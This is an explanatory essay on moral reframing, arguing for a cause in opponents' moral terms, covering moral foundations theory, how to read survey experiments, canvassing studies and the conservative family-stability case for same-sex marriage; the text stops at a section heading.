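# Arguing for a cause from the other side's values

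## What arguing from the other side's values means

Moral reframing means arguing for a position using the moral values of people who oppose it. American advocates have told conservatives that same-sex marriage supports stable families, that prison reform saves public money, and that supporting public health measures is part of being pro-life. People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe face a similar choice when they address conservatives. They can give their own reasons or look for reasons their listeners already accept.

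Advocates can argue for the same law, such as one allowing same-sex marriage, by appealing to different values. The familiar argument appeals to rights. On June 26, 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that states may not refuse marriage licenses to same-sex couples, and Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion opened with the Constitution's promise of liberty, as Eskridge recounts in *The Marriage Equality Cases and Constitutional Theory*. An advocate making this argument might tell a conservative, "Gay Americans deserve equal rights." Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, contrast this with an appeal to patriotism, "Gay Americans are proud and patriotic Americans." A third argument is that marriage holds couples together, so anyone who wants stable homes should want gay couples to marry.

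### The parts of the argument

Each version has a value premise (the value the advocate assumes the audience holds) and a linking claim (the factual claim that the cause serves that value). The conclusion follows from the two together.

| Version | Value premise | Linking claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Citizens should have equal rights | The old marriage law gives some citizens fewer rights than others |
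| Patriotism | The nation should honor its loyal members | Gay Americans are loyal members, and marriage is one of the honors |
| Family stability | Families should be stable | Marriage makes same-sex households more stable |

The versions rely on different kinds of evidence. The stability version contains a prediction that researchers can check against how long couples stay together. The patriotic version has two steps, and the slogan states only the first. A listener can agree that gay Americans serve in the army and love their country, and still think that this has nothing to do with marriage.

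The conclusion is also weaker than advocates tend to make it sound. "Families should be stable" and "marriage makes these families more stable" together give the listener a reason to support the law, but they don't show that it outweighs the listener's reasons to oppose the law, such as a religious teaching about what marriage is.

### Compromise, framing and the choice of speaker

Arguing from the other side's values changes the reasons an advocate gives for a policy but not the policy itself. An advocate who presents marriage as a support for family life is still asking for marriage, whereas settling for civil unions would be a compromise. Feinberg and Willer offer reframing as an alternative to compromise and suggest that compromise might often achieve less. They cite a study in which support for a Democratic presidential candidate depended more on the values he invoked than on how far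 left his policies were. But this is only one study, and it measured how people rate a candidate, not how legislators bargain. Compromise also gives opponents something they want, which reframing does not.

Framing is a broader term than moral reframing. Researchers use it for any central idea or story line that gives an issue its meaning. An advocate who talks about same-sex marriage mainly in terms of hospital visits and inheritance is framing it by stressing one aspect. A frame based on a moral concern, such as equal rights, is a moral frame. Using a moral frame counts as moral reframing only when the advocate picks the concern because the opposing audience holds it strongly.

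Advocates can also keep the same reasons and change who gives them, for instance by asking a retired general to make the equal-rights case. This is a different technique from rewording the argument, but the two are hard to separate in practice, because a conservative who hears patriotic language may guess that the speaker is conservative too. Feinberg and Willer report an experiment on environmental appeals in which reworded messages persuaded conservatives largely because they thought the values came from a conservative source. Some of the effect of rewording an argument may therefore come from trust in a supposed ally.

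### From Pascal to the laboratory

Feinberg and Willer open their review with advice from the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal. He wrote that a persuader has to consider which principles the listener accepts, then connect the matter in question to them. Pascal thought that people form opinions through the understanding and the will, and that most people believe what attracts them more than what someone has proved to them. He thought an argument is most likely to succeed when it agrees with both what the listener believes and what the listener wants. He gave rules only for proving things. He considered appealing to desires more useful but far harder, because desires differ between people and can differ as much within one person over time.

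The modern version began as an explanation of why American liberals and conservatives talk past each other. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) argued that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals do not recognize as moral. When a conservative defends a policy by appealing to loyalty or tradition, they wrote, liberals might as well be hearing "talk about theta waves". Matthew Feinberg of the University of Toronto and Robb Willer of Stanford University turned this idea into a technique, tested it, and popularized the term "moral reframing".

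Feinberg and Willer argue that this approach should work because people hold their moral convictions as part of who they are. An argument based on those convictions is therefore hard for them to dismiss, even when it supports a policy they would usually reject. A listener who sees a match between the argument and the conviction judges the argument more favorably and may change their attitude. Some studies also suggest simpler mechanisms. In one, conservatives responded better to reworded environmental messages partly because they found the new wording clear and easy to relate to.

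Few people argue this way unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked liberals and conservatives to write arguments that would persuade the other side, and offered a cash prize, but fewer than 10 percent of either group wrote a reframed argument. The lecture notes *Framing Changes Ethical Attitudes* report that about a third of the liberals wrote arguments that attacked conservative morality. Yet when shown a reframed argument next to a typical one, 64 percent of liberals and 85 percent of conservatives correctly picked the reframed argument as more persuasive. Most people can apparently recognize the technique but either do not think of it or do not know how to use it.

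Feinberg and Willer also suggest a deeper cause, that people experience their own moral convictions as objective truths and so struggle to see that others hold different ones. This may be right, but it has little support. *Framing Changes Ethical Attitudes* checks the sources they cite for it and concludes that none supplies the evidence.

### Moral foundations theory

To argue from an audience's values, an advocate needs some account of what those values are. Most research on reframing uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborators developed to explain how moral judgments are similar and different across cultures. The best-known version of the theory has five basic concerns. Care is the concern to prevent and relieve suffering. Fairness covers rights, justice and equal treatment. Loyalty covers duties to one's group, including patriotism. Authority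 covers respect for tradition and social order. Sanctity, which many papers call purity, covers disgust at what seems degrading and the sense that some things, such as the body, are sacred.

Researchers call care and fairness the individualizing values because they mainly protect individuals. They call loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding values because these tie people into groups and institutions. The labels are loose. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* notes that a concern for fairness can focus on a group, and a binding concern can focus on one person.

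Graham, Haidt and Nosek, in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), measured the five concerns in four studies. Liberals consistently endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three. Conservatives drew on all five more equally, so they care about fairness as well as loyalty. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, describes American liberals as scoring only slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness. An appeal to equal rights can therefore matter to a conservative, who will weigh it against other concerns that matter less to a liberal. If an advocate never mentions those other concerns, only opponents will appeal to them.

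Atari and colleagues have since revised the theory with data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality, which asks for equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, which asks that rewards and punishments fit a person's effort, merit or guilt. Anyone rewording a message needs to distinguish the two, because "fair" can mean either. An advocate could use proportionality to support same-sex marriage by arguing that couples who take on the duties of marriage have earned its benefits. It is less clear where proportionality falls politically. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes it as a bridge between liberals and conservatives, while *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* groups it with the binding values.

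There may be more moral foundations, and Feinberg and Willer mention evidence for one concerned with freedom. Critics also question how well the questionnaires measure the foundations, and whether the gap between left and right stays the same whichever group a question is about.

### How to read a survey experiment

Most of the evidence on reframing comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit, say, 1,000 conservatives and randomly assign half of them to read the reframed message. The other half, the control group, reads nothing or something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing. Everyone then answers the same question about the policy. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the message.

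Suppose 40 percent of the control group and 44 percent of the readers support the policy. The effect is four percentage points. It is also a 10 percent increase, which sounds bigger, since four is a tenth of 40. Either way, the message produced about four more supporters in every hundred readers.

The figure has a margin of error. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 500), about 3.1 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about two points below zero to about ten above, so a study of that size could not distinguish this effect from no effect. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval shrinks to roughly two to six points. Detecting small effects takes large samples, and a small study that reports a striking effect deserves some suspicion.

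The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of people surveyed. Only a handful of the studies that Feinberg and Willer reviewed had a control group, and the rest compared the reframed message with the usual one. If support were 40 percent in the control group, 38 percent among people who read the equal-rights message, and 42 percent among people who read the patriotic one, the two messages would differ by four points. But the patriotic message would have raised support by only two points, and the other two would come from the equal-rights message lowering it.

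Researchers often test the same messages on people who already agree with the cause. In most such studies, the wording made no significant difference to these people's support. Liberals, for example, supported universal health care about equally whether they read an argument from equality or one from purity. This would be good news for a speaker with a mixed audience, but Feinberg and Willer warn that many liberals in these studies already supported the policy so strongly that no message could raise their support further. Most survey experiments also record people's answers within minutes of their reading the message, before any opponent has replied.

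### Four questions to ask of a reframed argument

Four questions are useful to both the writer and the audience of such an argument. An argument can fail on any one of them.

1. Does the audience hold the value? An appeal to care that dwells on national security may miss liberals, for whom care chiefly means compassion for people who suffer.
2. Is the linking claim true? A recycling program promoted to thrifty voters as a way to save money fails if it costs more than it saves.
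3. How much of the cause does the value justify? Family stability may support marriage for same-sex couples who want it, but it gives unmarried couples no claim to equal recognition.
4. Can opponents claim the same value? An appeal to loyalty on behalf of undocumented immigrants meets the reply that loyalty goes first to fellow citizens.

Naming a foundation does not answer the first question precisely enough. Feinberg and Willer describe a survey of registered voters in California in which arguments for giving undocumented immigrants legal status persuaded conservatives only when they appealed to family unity, which Feinberg and Willer count as a form of loyalty. In the same review, they expect appeals to national pride to work better on conservatives than appeals to loyalties that reach beyond the nation. An advocate who knew only that conservatives value loyalty would not know which kind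 to appeal to.

The third question has caused trouble inside the movement for same-sex marriage. *What's Wrong with Obergefell*, a law review article, objects that the Court glorified marriage and so denied equal dignity to citizens in families without a marriage. The objection applies more strongly to an advocate who defends same-sex marriage by praising married life. The more persuasive that argument is, the more it suggests that unmarried households are second best, and some of the people the advocate set out to help live in such households.

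Listeners may accept a false linking claim, that is, a false claim that the policy promotes their values. They may also reject a true one because they distrust the speaker or because it clashes with what they have seen. Appealing to listeners' values gives them a reason to care, but they must still believe the linking claim. Feinberg and Willer list, among the likely reasons why reframed messages fail, that the message makes no compelling case that the policy promotes the value. A conservative who prizes stable families but thinks that a wedding has no effect on how long couples stay together has no reason yet to change his mind about marriage law.

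## Finding out what the audience values

In two writing tests that Feinberg and Willer published in 2015, fewer than one in ten people reframed their argument. For the first, they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, to recruit 93 liberals who favored same-sex marriage. Each wrote four or five sentences to convince conservatives who opposed it. Feinberg and Willer promised to show the arguments to real conservatives and to enter the writers who persuaded them in a drawing for $50. In the second test, 84 conservatives who wanted English to be the official language of the United States wrote for liberals who did not.

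Research assistants who did not know what the researchers expected then read every argument and marked whose morality it fitted, counting care and fairness as liberal and loyalty, authority and purity as conservative. They also marked arguments that challenged the audience's values. An argument could get more than one mark, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| What the argument did | Liberals writing for same-sex marriage | Conservatives writing for official English |
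|---|---|---|
| Made a moral case of any kind | 86% | 79% |
| Used values of the writer's own side | 74% | 70% |
| Used values of the readers' side | 9% | 8% |
| Contradicted values of the readers' side | 34% | 14% |

One liberal arguing for same-sex marriage told conservatives that "your religion should play no part in the laws of the United States", which asks a religious reader to give up a value before hearing the case. Liberals contradicted their readers' values significantly more often than they appealed to them. Among conservatives, the gap was small enough to be chance. But the two groups wrote about different issues, and same-sex marriage invites arguments about religion in a way that making English the official language does not. The difference therefore doesn't show that liberals are worse at appealing to the other side's values.

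Feinberg and Willer could not tell from these results what went wrong. The writers may not have thought of the technique, may not have known how to use it, or may have been unwilling to endorse a value they reject, even for a few sentences.

The scoring may also understate how well the writers did. An argument that gay couples deserve equal rights counted as liberal, but conservatives care about fairness too, so some of the 74 percent may have appealed to something their readers believed.

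### Guessing from ideology

The easiest way to learn what an audience values is to infer it from their politics. If the audience is conservative, for example, the advocate appeals to loyalty, authority or purity. Feinberg and Willer's persuasion experiments work this way, and so does most advice based on moral foundations theory. Critics have several objections to the theory, and each affects this inference differently.

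One objection is about cause and effect. In moral foundations theory, people's politics grow out of their instinctive judgments of right and wrong. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tested this with three panel data sets from two countries, in which the same people answered the same questions several times. Researchers can use such data to check whether a person's moral answers in one round predict his politics in the next, or the other way round. Political attitudes were stable over time, and there was some evidence that they predicted moral foundations better than foundations predicted them. According to a summary from Penn State, Hatemi's university, politics was two or three times better as a predictor, but Hatemi warns there that prediction "doesn't prove causation". An earlier study by two of the three researchers had found, to their surprise, that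 people's scores on the foundations were less stable than their political attitudes.

If politics predicts moral answers, an advocate can reasonably guess a listener's answers from his politics. But the guess is less useful if Hatemi and colleagues are right that politics shapes the moral answers rather than the reverse. An advocate who argues from loyalty is counting on the listener's loyalty to change his politics. If the listener's sense of what loyalty requires comes from his politics, he can decide that it doesn't require what the advocate wants.

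Other critics doubt the measurements. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a companion to the lecture notes *Framing Changes Ethical Attitudes*, explains that two groups' average scores are comparable only if people with the same degree of concern would give the same answers regardless of group. A churchgoer and an atheist might be equally disturbed by degradation, yet answer differently when asked whether chastity is an important virtue. The notes report that attempts to show this equivalence for the original moral foundations questionnaire have all or mostly failed. They also cite work by Davis and colleagues, who found that the purity questions work differently for religious and non-religious people and that the theory's main claims replicate poorly among Black Americans. The notes conclude that, on this evidence, researchers do not know whether liberals and conservatives have different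 moral profiles, although the two groups may well differ.

Another objection in the notes applies even if the surveys are sound. Conservatives in those surveys do not rank purity or authority above care and fairness, so an argument from harm should match their convictions about as well as an argument from purity. If so, matching cannot explain why conservatives would respond better to purity, and the notes leave open why reframing seems to work at all. One possible explanation is that conservatives trust a speaker who sounds conservative.

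Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested a version of this objection. They asked 375 people for their opinions on nine issues before and after reading short arguments. Some arguments relied on the binding values and others on care and fairness, and a control group got neither. For same-sex marriage, the binding argument was that stable relationships support a stable society and that children need the stability of marriage, while the care and fairness argument was that a ban is discrimination. Jansson and Strimling predicted that conservatives would respond to both kinds and liberals only to care and fairness, and their results supported this. People's own scores on the foundations also predicted which arguments moved them, which supports the theory.

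The study divided 375 people by politics and again by type of argument, so each comparison rests on a small group. The result is also somewhat at odds with Feinberg and Willer's experiment on same-sex marriage, in which conservatives responded better to loyalty than to fairness. Still, it suggests that an equal-rights argument can also persuade conservatives, and that binding arguments are an extra option with them.

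People called conservative also differ in their values. *Social Justice and Social Order* reports two studies in which liberals and conservatives each had a morality centered on the group, based on social justice for liberals and social order for conservatives. Only libertarians had no such group-centered morality. Many libertarians in the United States vote with conservatives, so an advocate who speaks to a free-market audience about loyalty and authority may be appealing to values they don't hold.

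### Asking people directly

An advocate who has time can survey the audience before writing any messages, as researchers did for *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Concern for loyalty was correlated with beliefs against masks, and the reasons people gave for avoiding masks suggested that they cared about personal liberty. The questionnaire had no questions about liberty, so the researchers would have missed it if they had relied only on its scores. They didn't use care or fairness because people who scored high on those were already more likely to wear masks. They wrote one set of messages appealing to loyalty to America and another appealing to liberty.

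Their reasoning is sensible, since an advocate needs a value held by the people who still disagree. But a value that is more common among a cause's opponents may be one of their reasons for opposing it. Someone who refuses a mask in the name of liberty has already decided what liberty means in this case, so an appeal to liberty can't help until the advocate changes that person's mind about what it means.

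A group survey still assigns the same value to everyone in the group. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, compared guessing people's values with asking each person. It reports three experiments on climate change messages with 3,455 participants. Two of the samples were preregistered, balanced between left and right, and matched to the census. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion, so an advocate who assumed that conservatives put purity first would have been wrong about most of them.

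Reinero and colleagues found that fitting a message to a person's actual top value modestly raised concern about climate change, belief that action can help, and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption about the person's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives, the people reframing is usually meant for.

*Green and Good* reports another preregistered experiment on climate messages, with 715 American adults. Messages matched to the foundations a person endorsed did no better on policy support or on how effective readers judged them to be. Readers did rate mismatched messages as less effective. Both studies found that a bad match hurts, but only the first found that a good match helps. If that pattern holds beyond climate change, advocates should worry more about choosing a mismatched value than about missing the perfect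 one, and appealing to care is the safest choice.

However, care may not always be the best value to appeal to. Much environmental advocacy already relies on it, and conservatives who remain unconvinced have presumably heard the argument many times, so an advocate may have the least new to say about the value a person ranks highest. "Care" also leaves open whom people care about. A coal miner may put compassion first and think of the families in his town who would lose their income, so an advocate also needs to ask him who is likely to get hurt.

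### Listening in conversation

Canvassers can learn what voters value by listening to them on the doorstep. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, by Kalla, Levine and Broockman, reports a preregistered field experiment with 52 canvassers who talked to 1,034 voters. The canvassers worked for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights. They listened for the moral values each voter expressed and then based their appeal on those values.

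The canvassers were using deep canvassing, a long conversation in which the canvasser asks open questions, avoids judging the answers and shares a personal story. The Leadership Lab, part of the LGBTQ center in Los Angeles, developed the method. Planned Parenthood Maine Action Fund's *Bridging the Gap Deep Canvassing Program* describes how staff in Maine adopted it in 2015 and later added moral foundations theory to give volunteers a concrete way to connect with anyone they met. Kalla told KFF Health News that the Maine canvassers work the values a voter emphasizes into their stories.

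*Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention* (Selterman, Welker and Duong, 2025) describes how canvassers asked voters about their values and their views on abortion while listening for a particular moral foundation, such as care or loyalty. Some voters then heard a standard message for abortion rights, and others heard a reworded one, such as "It is only fair that women are supported in their decisions."

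Suppose a voter says that when her niece got pregnant, everyone in the family had an opinion and nobody offered to help. A canvasser working from a party list might have planned to talk about tradition, but now he can talk about families standing by one another. Unlike in a survey, the voter can correct him if he has misunderstood her, before he builds an argument on the mistake.

The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action. The effect on policy attitudes was less clear, and Kalla, Levine and Broockman claim only "some evidence" of change. A voter who already supported legal abortion may become more willing to call a senator without having changed her mind about anything. That matters to a campaign, but moral reframing is meant to persuade opponents. Others have described the results more confidently. Selterman and colleagues write that voters expressed significantly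 more support for abortion rights after the reworded message. Planned Parenthood Maine Action Fund, which has an interest in the program's success, cites a 2018 study, apparently the same one, as showing that the canvassing increases support for such policies.

Kalla, Levine and Broockman contrast their results with an earlier study, in which long-form canvassing had no effect on abortion attitudes. The tailored appeals may explain the difference, but comparing two separate studies cannot show that they do, since the canvassers, the voters and the year may also have mattered.

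Listening also takes a lot of work. The experiment had about one canvasser for every 20 voters, and the Maine program puts its volunteers through a series of training sessions first. Op-ed writers and speakers at party conventions cannot do this with each reader or listener, but they can hold a dozen such conversations with people like their audience before they start writing.

### Whether the skill can be taught

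Selterman and colleagues tested whether an online course called Perspectives could help. It has five to eight half-hour modules, one of which introduces the moral foundations with digital flashcards. In the first study, 775 students enrolled, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to take the course first or to wait. About seven weeks later, the students took a six-question quiz. Each question named an issue, such as health care or police spending, and a liberal or conservative to persuade, and the student picked the most effective moral argument from a list. Students who had taken the course got 61 percent right, and those still waiting got 49 percent, a difference of less than one question. The course helped students on the left and right about equally.

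In the second study, 300 students took the same quiz before and after the course. Their average rose from 3.36 to 4.07 correct answers. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from the rest of the semester's classes or from seeing the questions a second time.

The first study is stronger because it had a control group, but only 426 of its 775 students took the quiz, and the researchers dropped another 106 for reasons such as finishing too quickly or too late. Dropping those 106 did not change the result, but nobody knows how the 349 who never took the quiz would have done. Two of the three authors work for the Constructive Dialogue Institute, which created the course.

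The bigger problem is that the answer key always treated loyalty or purity wording as right for a conservative target, because that is what the course teaches. The students learned to guess from ideology more consistently. If Reinero and colleagues are right that most conservatives put care first, a student could score full marks and still choose the wrong argument for the conservative he is talking to. In a side result, students who valued purity most did worse on the quiz and students who valued care most did better, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This may be a hint of the same problem, but only a hint, because the quiz mixed liberal and conservative targets.

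Choosing an argument from a list is also much easier than writing one, as the researchers acknowledge. Some people are also unwilling to use an argument even when they know it works. Among the people in Feinberg and Willer's research who correctly picked the reframed argument, 20 percent of the liberals and 6 percent of the conservatives were still reluctant to use it with others. A course can give these people practice, but they may object on principle.

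### A procedure, and the signs of a wrong guess

Suppose an advocate wants a conservative rural county to pay for a drug treatment clinic. She could go about it like this.

1. Write the guess as a sentence that someone in the audience might say. "People here look after their own" is more useful than "loyalty", because a resident can tell her that it's wrong.
2. Ask several residents why they oppose the clinic before giving any reasons for it, and write down their words. A man who says that addicts made their choice is talking about proportionality. She would have missed this if she had only asked about loyalty.
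3. Check who holds the value. If the residents who talk most about looking after their own already want the clinic, she needs a value that matters to the others.
4. If she cannot ask anyone, start from care, and talk about harm to people the audience knows, such as children in the county whose parents are addicted.
5. Show the reworded argument to some residents, a plain one to others and, if possible, nothing to a third group, then ask all of them for their opinion.

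If residents rate the reworded argument as less convincing than the plain one, she has probably guessed wrong about what they value. Other signs come up in conversation and take judgment to recognize. A resident may correct her description of him ("That's not why I'm against it"), object to the value itself, or ask why she is suddenly talking like a preacher. If he politely agrees and then changes the subject, his reaction is harder to interpret, because he may hold the value but see no connection with the clinic.

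If he says, "Of course we should look after our own, but those clinics don't get anyone clean," she has guessed the value correctly and he doubts the linking claim. Switching to a different value would be a mistake. She needs evidence about how many patients recover.

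## Same-sex marriage argued as a support for stable families

Michael Kinsley, who edited *The New Republic* for much of the 1980s, first heard of gay marriage from a man who wanted to defend it on conservative grounds. Conservatives at the time were arguing that marriage civilizes men, mostly thinking of poor men. The man reasoned, as Kinsley (2004) recalled, that if marriage turns wild men into useful citizens, male couples need it most. He never sent his essay. The magazine asked a young writer, Andrew Sullivan, instead, and put his version on its cover in August 1989.

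### The case in its own texts

Sullivan's *Here Comes The Groom* begins with a New York court ruling that let a gay man stay in his dead partner's rent-controlled apartment because he counted as family. Several cities had also begun to register "domestic partners", unmarried couples who could then claim some of the benefits of marriage. Sullivan disliked both developments. He wrote that nobody could say who qualified, since two college friends or an elderly woman and her live-in nurse might register. He also objected that straight couples could collect benefits without the obligations of marriage, which lowered marriage's standing.

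Sullivan thought society had good reason to give married couples approval and legal advantages in return for a deeper commitment that is harder to leave. He called marriage an anchor, "if an arbitrary and weak one", and wrote that not to promote it "would be to ask too much of human virtue". He therefore argued that gay couples should have marriage itself. He expected it to make them more secure and more careful with money, and he called same-sex marriage a public health measure in the wake of AIDS.

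The journalist Jonathan Rauch argued in a 2004 book that same-sex marriage would support stable families. Bazelon (2004), in *Gays growing up and moving on*, praised his strategy of appealing to social conservatives on their own terms. In a 2008 interview, Pew Research Center's *An Argument For Same-Sex Marriage*, Rauch said that America has too few marriages, and that gay people were asking to "care for each other so society doesn't have to". Many gay couples already lived as if married, often with children, and he thought that excluding them from marriage taught everyone else that marriage was optional. In his book, he also warned that straight couples who might otherwise marry would choose "marriage-lite", as Publishers Weekly's review, *Gay Marriage*, calls it.

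Theodore Olson, who had served in the Reagan and George W. Bush administrations, was suing in 2010 to overturn Proposition 8, California's voter-approved ban on same-sex marriage. In *The Conservative Case for Gay Marriage*, Olson (2010) argued that marriage makes people think beyond their own needs and that his fellow conservatives should be pleased when gay couples want to marry. After a few paragraphs he turned to a second value, equal rights, citing the Declaration of Independence and Lincoln, and he spent most of the article on it.

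David Cameron, the British prime minister, told his party's conference in October 2011 that gay marriage was about equality, but "also about something else: commitment", as HuffPost quotes him. He said Conservatives believe that society is stronger when people make vows to each other. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gay marriage on the way… but not quite yet* (2011) quotes him as concluding, "I support gay marriage because I'm a Conservative."

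These writers differ in emphasis, but their shared argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Marriage settles people. A public promise that is hard to break keeps couples together and makes them more responsible.
2. Spouses look after each other, so fewer people depend on the state when they are sick or old.
3. Marriage protects children, and many gay couples are raising children.
4. Conservatives want more households of this kind.
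5. Gay couples will live together whatever the law says. If they can't marry, courts and cities will invent substitutes, and straight couples will use those too.
6. Letting gay couples marry does not weaken anyone else's marriage.
7. Conservatives should therefore support same-sex marriage.

Step 4 is the value premise, and the linking claims come before and after it. A conservative could accept the first four steps and still prefer to leave the law alone. Step 5 is meant to rule that out, because under it the real choice is between marriage for gay couples and a growing set of weaker arrangements for everybody. Step 6 is the one opponents reject.

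### What the audience meant by a stable family

Conservatives clearly value stable families, and some saw themselves in the argument. Jonah Goldberg, a conservative columnist who opposed gay marriage, wrote in National Review that an excerpt from Rauch's book read almost as if Rauch had aimed it at him. Cameron met more resistance. Some Conservative members of Parliament told him not to expect their support, according to UPI's *Cameron* (2011), and when the House of Commons voted in 2013, more of his party's members opposed the bill than backed it.

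Rauch (2010) had already offered an explanation for such resistance among Americans. In *Red Families, Blue Families, Gay Families*, he noticed that gay marriage was far more controversial in America than adoption by gay couples, although adoption involves a child who has no say. He reasoned that if opponents mainly disliked gay people, adoption should have been more controversial. He borrowed an answer from the law professors Naomi Cahn and June Carbone. As he summarized them, "families form adults" in conservative regions. Young people have sex, marry when a baby comes or might come, and grow up by taking on the duties of a family. This system works only while sex, marriage and children stay linked. In liberal regions "adults form families". People finish their education before they marry, and may never have children.

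Gay couples fit the liberal pattern perfectly. Rauch wrote that people who live by the conservative pattern see same-sex marriage as the last blow to the link between sex and parenthood, which contraception and divorce had already damaged. Both groups say they value the family, but liberals mean a lasting commitment between two adults, while conservatives mean that link. An advocate who appeals to "stable families" may therefore name a value the audience holds but misunderstand what the audience means by it. Rauch thought the conservative opposition had "a kind of integrity", although he maintained that gay marriage made sense even in the traditionalists' own terms.

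### The conservative reply

Maggie Gallagher, who founded the National Organization for Marriage to fight same-sex marriage, gave the reply in the conservative online journal Public Discourse (2012). She credited much of it to her former employer David Blankenhorn, head of a think tank called the Institute for American Values. She argued that sex between men and women creates children, who need the care of both parents. Couples left to themselves often fail to provide it, and the whole society suffers. Societies developed marriage to address this problem, and its rules steer couples toward raising their children together.

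In his own version, described in *David Blankenhorn And The Battle Over Same-Sex Marriage* (Oppenheimer, 2012), Blankenhorn added that marriage unites biological, social and legal parenthood. No same-sex couple can unite all three, since at least one partner is not the child's biological parent. He argued that if the law calls their union a marriage, it must redefine marriage as a private relationship whose meaning the partners decide, a change he called deinstitutionalization. Straight couples would then learn from the law that marriage exists for the adults in it, and fewer would feel bound to marry before having children or to stay married for the children's sake.

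Other conservatives extended the point. *Marriage Envy*, in *The New Atlantis*, traces the demand for gay marriage to an older idea that marriage follows love. It treats the high divorce rate as possible evidence of how strongly people believe this, since a marriage that rests on love ends when the love does. *Another Less Famous, But More Telling, Gay Marriage Conversion*, in *The American Spectator*, asks what institution will serve the old purposes of marriage once marriage means something else.

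Olson answered the claim about procreation by pointing out that the state allows marriage for elderly people, prisoners, and couples who don't intend to have children. This is a strong point against the view that every marriage must produce a child, but a weaker one against Gallagher, who was defending a norm. She could reply that an elderly husband and wife still fit the pattern that guides younger couples, while two men don't.

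So opponents can also appeal to stable families, and they still do. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) describes a coalition of dozens of conservative and religious organizations that began a new campaign against same-sex marriage in 2026, with a case centered on children.

### Evidence for the linking claims

The dispute over step 6 is partly factual. If Gallagher and Blankenhorn were right, we would expect straight couples to marry less, divorce more or have more children outside marriage after the law changed. Olson reported that the opposing lawyer in the Proposition 8 case could not think of any harm to heterosexual marriage when the judge asked him to name it. But a lawyer's failure to answer is poor evidence about a slow change in customs.

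Advocates also liked to point out that Massachusetts, the first state to marry gay couples, had the lowest divorce rate in the country. Rauch admitted to enjoying this comparison but cautioned that people in Massachusetts marry late, and that couples who marry late divorce less whether or not gay marriage is legal.

Better evidence comes from comparing the same states before and after they changed their laws. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, reviewed two decades of such studies and found no consistent sign that same-sex marriage had reduced marriage or increased divorce among straight couples. This is strong evidence against predictions of quick damage. It cannot rule out an effect that takes two generations to appear, which Gallagher's argument allows for, but a harm that studies have not clearly detected after twenty years is a weak reason to refuse people a marriage license.

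The claim that marriage settles people had little evidence behind it in 1989. Sullivan's "own guess" was that most gay people would embrace commitment at least as much as straight people. Gay couples did want to marry. The Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) reports more than 800,000 married same-sex couples by 2025. The RAND review reported more stable relationships among same-sex couples once the law recognized them, which supports Sullivan. But it is hard to show that marriage caused this stability, because couples who already expect to stay together are more likely to marry, and researchers could not assign couples to marry at random.

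Both sides used research on children to support step 3. Blankenhorn joined the public debate in 2004, when a reporter told him that a psychologist saw no advantage in having two married straight parents. He had spent ten years arguing that children need fathers and felt he had to object. But much of the research behind his concern compares children who live with both parents with children whose fathers have left. Unlike a single mother's household, a household with two mothers has a second adult and often a second income, so those comparisons don't show whether children are worse off for lack of a father or for lack of a second parent.

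Step 5 has some support from France, which in 1999 created a civil pact open to both same-sex and straight couples. Straight couples took it up in large numbers, as one would expect if Rauch is right. But some of them might never have married, and the pact gave those couples a legal tie they would otherwise have lacked.

### The opponent who changed sides

Blankenhorn, who had been a leading defense witness for Proposition 8, announced in the *New York Times* in June 2012 that he now accepted same-sex marriage. His change of mind looks like the best evidence that the stability argument works. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reports that he credited conversations with Rauch for much of the change.

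Blankenhorn's reasons were different, though. Weinstein's *One of the Most Prominent Marriage Equality Critics Dramatically Recants* lists the equal dignity of gay love, comity (people who disagree have to live together) and respect for an emerging consensus. Blankenhorn also wrote that he was dismayed by the hostility toward gay people he saw among opponents. He had not accepted step 6. The Volokh Conspiracy's *David Blankenhorn Changes His Mind About SSM* (2012) quotes him as saying that gay marriage was still "a significant contributor to marriage's continuing deinstitutionalization" and "I am not recanting any of it." Gallagher predicted that people would treat the article as a recantation anyway, and Weinstein's headline shows that some did.

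Blankenhorn had given up a different claim, that opposing gay marriage helps marriage. He told Oppenheimer that after years of fighting, there was no evidence that the fight had made the public value marriage more. He hoped that gay and straight people could now campaign together for marrying before having children and for marriage over cohabitation. He also wanted them to discuss whether people should think twice before using reproductive technology that denies children the chance to know their biological parents. Many same-sex couples have children that way. The value that led him to accept their marriages also gave him a reason to question how they form families, and an advocate who seeks such an ally should expect both the support and the questioning.

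Blankenhorn was not a typical conservative either. He described himself as a liberal and said he had voted for Obama. Opponents had called him a bigot after the trial, and Gallagher, who remained his friend, expected advocates of gay marriage to conclude from his change of mind that stigma works. Blankenhorn said that the abuse was painful but that he had always tried to act with integrity. Because his change of mind had so many possible causes, it is weak evidence that any one argument persuaded him.

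### The households left out

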